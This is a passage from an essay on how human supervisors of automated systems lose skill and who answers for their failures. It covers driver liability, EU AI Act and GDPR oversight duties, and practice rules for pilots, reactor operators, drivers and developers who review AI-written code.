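Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and on 9 November it was still asking the appeal court to throw the verdict out (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). I found no ruling on the appeal, so this split of responsibility between driver and manufacturer may not last.

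This case, like the Tempe crash, involved a failure of attention, so neither shows how a court would treat a driver who was watching the road but no longer knew how to respond.

### What European law asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing skill. Its rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the companies that supply these systems to design each one so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

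Organisations that use the systems have a separate duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

Neither duty applies yet. The EU postponed both in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The regulation also weakened a general duty to make sure that staff understand AI, so employers now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

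Even when they apply, the two articles will contain no rules on how an overseer should stay competent once the AI does the routine work, such as a minimum amount of practice or a test. One could read "necessary competence" as a continuing condition, so that an employer breaks the law when an overseer's skill falls too low. But an employer that never tests its overseers won't know when that happens. The World Economic Forum essay on the oversight paradox similarly argues that the law can guarantee that a person is able to step in, but not that they can still tell when they should.

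Some companies may be doing even less than the text asks. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have competent oversight.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied for much longer. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them. An employer can't get round this by having someone click "approve". Official guidelines from 2018, which Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, say that oversight has to be meaningful and that the person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it.

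The AEPD suggests checking whether reviewers have the authority, training, independence and means, including time, to disagree with the machine. In its example, someone who must review 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, would have to read 21 pages a minute, so even a well-qualified reviewer could not review them properly. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes a real case in which advisers were allowed to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, poor training and pressure from the organisation often kept them from doing so.

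Under Article 22, a decision arguably counts as automated if the reviewer no longer has the skill to judge it. This helps the reviewer, because the organisation then has to answer for that. A Level 2 driver gets no such help, because the law treats them as the driver whether or not they can still do the job. The Article 22 guidelines, like the AI Act, require competence without saying how to maintain it.

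These European rules also don't cover most of the supervisors discussed so far. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly. A developer's coding agent is not usually classed as high-risk, and neither is a chatbot that drafts a student's report, although a system that marks the report may be.

### Who signs for code and coursework?

Institutions themselves set most of the rules for code and coursework, and they usually hold the person who submits the work responsible for all of it. The Linux kernel does this through its sign-off line. LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, requires contributors to review AI-generated code before asking anyone else to look at it. Contributors remain accountable for the code and should be able to answer questions about it, and this second condition is the closest any of these rules comes to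 a check on competence.

Companies that sell AI tools also pass responsibility to their customers. GitHub's terms for its coding assistant, Copilot, make users responsible for the suggestions they include in their code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users bear almost the entire burden of overseeing AI agents. Vendors tell them to double-check the output, but the tools have hardly any features that would let users do this well.

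Harvard's 2023 guidelines on generative AI also make people responsible for any AI-generated material in the work they produce or publish. The committee that sets standards for medical journals says a chatbot can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper's accuracy, so the human authors are responsible for the whole paper.

Holding people responsible for errors in work they submit or approve seems fair to a student but may not be fair to a developer. A student who loses marks for a false claim learns that they should have checked it, and the mistake does little harm to anyone else. A developer who approves a faulty change to a payment system can harm thousands of customers. They may have had ten minutes to read 5,000 lines because a manager wanted the feature that day, but the sign-off line records only who approved the change.

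### Moral crumple zones

Such a developer can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the confused crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly. Elish argued that calling this pilot error leaves out automation's part in creating the situation and in leaving pilots with less practice at flying by hand. Of these cases, this is the closest to an example of people being blamed for lacking a skill that their work no longer let them practise.

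The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez was the only one prosecuted, although the NTSB had also found serious failings at Uber, but she had more control over the outcome than an operator in a moral crumple zone would have. The Tesla jury did not put all the blame on the driver. I think Elish's idea is best used as a warning to ask what the operator could have done, since excusing every operator would be as wrong as blaming one who could not have prevented the failure.

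*Keeping an Eye on AI* sets out a framework in which people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise the problem and have enough control to act on it. An overseer who lacks either is responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

Ben Green, who reviewed government policies on overseeing algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable. An agency might hesitate to let an unreliable system decide who gets a benefit, but go ahead if a caseworker has to approve each decision. If the caseworker can't spot the errors, the public gains nothing from the approval, but the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker.

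Green would therefore require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as the policy assumes. Tests with planted errors could supply some of that evidence. The drawback is that gathering evidence delays adoption. If the existing process relies on tired officials who make even more mistakes than the algorithm, people will go on suffering from those mistakes in the meantime.

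### Does blame make people more careful?

A good reply to Elish and Green is that people take more care when they have to answer for the result. If nobody is responsible for a change to the code, each reviewer may assume that another has read it. A driver who expects to be held responsible for a crash has a reason to leave the phone alone. Removing all responsibility from the supervisor would remove that reason, and in Tempe a more careful supervisor would probably have saved a life.

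This works for attention and deference, because people can choose to look up or to read the code before approving it. It works much less well for skill. In Gan and Gan's example, a reviewer with no specialist training finds about 13% of errors and flags 5% of sound work. Suppose fear of blame makes this reviewer more suspicious but no better at telling good work from bad.

| Share of sound work flagged | Errors found by the untrained reviewer | Errors found by a reviewer who catches half at a 5% false-alarm rate |
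|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 50% |
| 20% | 37% | 79% |

The frightened but untrained reviewer now holds up a fifth of sound work and still misses nearly two-thirds of the errors. To find 90% of the errors, the reviewer would have to reject about 78% of the sound work. A manager would probably replace the reviewer, or tell them to approve more, long before that.

Blame could still help indirectly, by giving unskilled people a reason to train, ask for help or refuse the job. A driver who knows they are badly out of practice is partly at fault if they set off in heavy traffic anyway. But blame only helps this way if people know what they can't do, and the Finnish accountants didn't find out until their software was gone. Employees may also be unable to refuse a job, or to find time for training their employer hasn't scheduled.

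The employer is in a better position on both counts, since it can test its reviewers, pay for their practice and decide how much work each one has to check. I would therefore hold supervisors responsible for staying attentive and for admitting when a task is beyond their ability, and hold the employer responsible for whether they had the skill and time to do the job. Private drivers have no employer, so most of the employer's share of responsibility has to fall on the carmaker, which decides how much the car demands of an out-of-practice driver and how safely it stops if the driver doesn't respond.

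## What keeps a supervisor's skills alive?

Employers and regulators can do a lot to keep supervisors capable, but the remedy has to match the problem. A driver who has hardly driven by hand for three years needs practice, which a camera that checks where they are looking won't provide. A developer who approves code without reading it probably needs more time or fewer interruptions rather than a refresher course.

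| Remedy | What it repairs | Has anyone tested it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory practice with regular tests | Lost practice | Reactor operators and pilots have to do it, but the evidence is correlational | Paid hours and simulators |
| Voluntary work by hand | Lost practice | Mostly advice | Slower work |
| Using AI for hints and explanations instead of answers | Poor learning | Yes, and it helped in four of six randomised experiments | More effort for the learner |
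| Explaining accepted work to someone else | Poor learning | Teachers report good results, without comparison groups | Two people's time |
| Driver monitoring | Lapsed attention | Crash investigators found serious flaws in one system | Equipment and unwanted alerts |
| Recording one's own view before seeing the AI's | Potentially all three | Partly | Much of the time the AI would save |
| Breaks and shorter shifts | Lapsed attention | Only proposed for people who oversee AI agents | More staff |

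### Jobs with a legal minimum of practice

US reactor operators have to keep working at the controls to stay qualified. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires them to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under a qualified operator's direction, including a complete tour of the plant, before resuming their duties.

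Operators get no practice at emergencies during an uneventful shift, so they also go through continuous retraining, with a written exam and an annual operating test. In the standard programme, they practise responding to losses of coolant, electrical power and feedwater every year, and to a longer list of events, including a malfunction of an automatic control system, every two years. They can do this on a simulator. Those who do badly get accelerated retraining.

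The annual test matters as much as the minimum hours, because it can show that someone needs more practice than the rule requires. A possible weakness of the rules is that senior operators get credit for directing an exercise while someone else works the controls. This suits their usual job but gives them no practice using the controls themselves. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a presentation by the US nuclear regulator, announced plans to revise the licensing rules, but the minimum number of shifts was still in force in August 2026.

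Airline pilots have a lower minimum. eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, and those made in an approved simulator count. This does little to maintain the skill of navigating without the flight computer, which gave the Boeing 747 pilots in Casner's experiment the most trouble. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists further manoeuvres that airlines must include in training, such as flying a departure and an arrival by hand and coping with unreliable airspeed readings, which nearly all of Casner's pilots handled badly.

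The evidence for these minimums is indirect. Pilots with recent practice tend to fly better by hand, but Gan and Gan note that none of the evidence from aviation or nuclear power isolates how the amount of practice affects people's ability to detect errors unaided. Seven shifts or three landings may be more practice than people need, or less.

### Encouraging pilots to fly by hand

The FAA has mostly relied on encouragement to get pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. Its non-binding safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (January 2013) cited an increase in manual handling errors and urged airlines to give pilots opportunities to practise, for example when their workload was low.

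Government auditors followed up three years later. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Of nine randomly selected airlines, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew.

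None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to fly manually. The auditors asked the FAA to develop standards for judging whether pilots got enough training. The FAA agreed and pointed to the manual manoeuvres in its new training rule, but the auditors replied that the FAA hadn't explained how it knew these would be enough.

The information was still missing years later. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the FAA proposed surveying airlines in 2020 about how they had responded to a follow-up alert, because it had found no other source for this. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a separate survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. Thirty per cent admitted knowing little about how well their pilots flew by hand.

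The FAA's 2022 guidance goes further than the original alert, recommending that pilots fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially whole flights. But it advises airlines not to set quotas, such as ten hours a month, without validated scientific evidence. This is sensible because a pilot who is short of hours at the end of the month might switch off the autopilot in bad weather. However, researchers can't work out a good quota while so few airlines record how often their pilots fly by hand.

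European regulators are warier of practice on passenger flights. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, encourages manual flying in its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), but asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots should do it. The bulletin reports that some European airlines require full automation except for takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. According to FlightGlobal, European flight data showed more unstable approaches at airlines that allowed such practice. That is a drawback, but it may also show how much the pilots needed the practice.

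Simulators let pilots practise without risk to passengers. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But simulator sessions can become predictable. The auditors cite a 2013 NASA study which found that the responses pilots practise in training may not carry over to unexpected emergencies. The FAA now suggests including surprises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual computer guidance. Sunjoo Advani, whose company ran the airline survey, argues that simulators are also too forgiving and can't build the confidence that pilots gain on real flights.

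### What training and monitoring do for drivers

Drivers are not required to practise a minimum amount, and much of the training the industry offers them covers the automation rather than driving itself. The San Francisco road study showed that practising takeovers makes drivers quicker at the takeover procedure, but this practice would not keep them good at emergency braking.

Some driving schools teach people to use driver assistance. *Exploring ADAS driver training in driving academies* (Kim, Calvert and Hagenzieker, 2026) reports interviews with 14 instructors who had taught such courses in four European countries. The instructors said the courses made drivers more confident and less likely to rely too much on the automation. They favoured combining theory, track practice and road driving. These are the instructors' impressions, not measurements of how their students drove afterwards.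 Greater confidence could be harmful if a driver's skill has not also improved.

The instructors also recommended that new drivers learn basic driving skills before taking a course on assistance systems. Learning in this order would protect skill formation in a way a later course could not, because beginners would already know how to steer and judge speed without help.

Driver monitoring can only help keep drivers attentive, and a poor system may not do even that, as the San Antonio crash showed. A better camera would detect more distracted drivers, but it wouldn't show whether an attentive driver knows how to respond.

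The simplest way for a Level 2 driver to stay in practice is to switch the system off on some trips. To practise emergency manoeuvres, they would need a simulator or a track. Without long-term studies of drivers' manual skills, nobody can say how much practice is enough.

### Practice routines for developers

Many developers already limit their use of AI. IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding* cites a 2026 survey of 30,903 developers in which 59% said they intentionally avoided AI at work or school. Seventeen per cent gave losing job skills as a reason.

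Cassidy Williams, who works on developer experience at GitHub, told IT Brew that people who want to keep their manual coding skills should keep writing code. This is the most direct remedy for lost practice, though tracing a bug without the agent is probably better practice for a reviewer than writing routine code.

Ed Frederici, chief technology officer at the software company Appfire, recommends that developers orally defend the AI-written code they accept. A developer who has to explain to a colleague why a change is sound has a reason to read it properly, and may discover that they don't understand it. The colleague could make this harder by asking how the change might fail, or by having the developer alter it without the AI.

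Neither Williams nor Frederici cites a trial. The closest evidence comes from the programmers in the Trio trial who asked the AI only about concepts. But they had chosen to work that way, and they were learning a new skill rather than maintaining an old one.

Frederici says he no longer writes code daily but keeps his knowledge of software architecture by thinking critically about everything his company develops. That may be true, but people are poor judges of their own retained skill, and the airline pilots overrated their hand-flying. He also suggests that companies watch for a rise in a developer's defects or security incidents. Those numbers could rise because the developer has more code to review, and a good agent could keep them low while the developer's skill declines. Testing whether the developer catches deliberately planted errors would give a clearer answer.

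Rotating duties could help if it changes the kind of work people do. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. *Flying the Needles* similarly recommends that long-haul pilots switch more often to short-haul routes, where they would get more landings. A software team could have each member spend one week in five fixing bugs without an agent. Moving a developer from supervising one agent to supervising another would add variety without giving them practice at programming, and they would also have to learn a new codebase.

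### Prompts, pauses and breaks

Mitchell and colleagues list many other ways software makers and employers could keep the people who oversee AI agents engaged. Their paper doesn't test any of them, though some come from earlier experiments.

The most promising method is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This keeps the AI's answer from influencing theirs and gives them practice at judging alone. If they later find out who was right, they also get the feedback that automation usually takes away. The records would also give the employer an ongoing measure of each person's unaided performance, as long as someone eventually establishes the correct answers.

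A doctor can easily judge a scan before seeing the software's reading, but it is harder for a developer to form an independent view once an agent has written the code. Before starting the agent, the developer could write down how they would solve the problem and what could go wrong. They could also review the change before reading an automated reviewer's comments.

In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), prompts that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike systems that do this. Less over-reliance while using an AI also does not show that people will keep a skill for months. In later research on learning, making economics students read alone before they used an AI tutor did not help them, though the same delay might still suit experts, who already know how to do the task.

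Software can also make people pause, by prompting a reviewer to say what evidence would change their mind or by blocking a risky step until someone has explicitly checked it. Too many of these requests would bring back the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. They therefore suggest letting the agent do some things without approval and reserving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. For example, an agent might freely edit a test copy of a program but need permission to delete a customer database.

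Another suggestion is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes together. The reviewer gets fewer interruptions and can see how the changes fit together. But they spend longer out of the loop, and a large batch is harder to check, so the units would have to stay small.

Employers could watch for signs of fading attention, such as increasingly quick approvals or a reviewer's failure to catch planted errors. A missed error could trigger a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company times each review can leave the window open without reading.

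Better software won't help much if the workload is impossible. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline cases. The researchers used the workshops and research on job satisfaction to develop 12 recommendations for designing oversight software, but they have yet to show that following them helps people catch more errors.

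Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes oversight among several people. These measures can restore attention, but a supervisor who has lost a skill still needs to practice it.

### Why voluntary practice lapses

Pilots who want to practise manual flying often have good reasons not to. According to the airline survey, many fear that an imprecise manual approach will show up in the flight data their employer monitors. Less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, although they probably need it more. An examiner told the US auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during graded checks, to reduce the chance of a mistake. Airline policy can also discourage practice. In a survey cited by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, 62% of respondents in Latin America and the Caribbean said their airline did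 not support manual flying without limitations.

Developers are also under pressure not to practise. If an agent can write a feature in ten minutes and the developer needs a day, writing it by hand for practice makes them late this week. The benefit may come two years later, when they catch a fault that would otherwise have reached customers, and nobody will connect that with the day's practice. A tight deadline makes the delay more harmful without increasing the later benefit.

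Most of a reactor operator's required practice is part of the job, but a developer who practices gives up output that the agent could have produced. If a team of ten spent a fifth of its time studying code, as Goedecke suggests engineers may one day need to do, it would lose the work of two full-time developers.

An employer can limit the time spent on unaided practice by requiring it for only a sample of the work. Suppose a developer reviews 40 changes a week, and judging a change before seeing the automated reviewer's comments adds 15 minutes. Doing this for every change would take ten extra hours a week, but doing it for four would take one. Choosing the four at random keeps the developer from picking only the easy ones. The employer would have to test whether four a week is enough to maintain the skill.

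Developers will skip that hour in a busy week unless the employer schedules it and lowers output targets to match. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend removing targets that discourage careful checking. Managers should also keep practice results out of performance reviews, or developers will have the same reason for avoiding unaided work as pilots have for avoiding manual flying.
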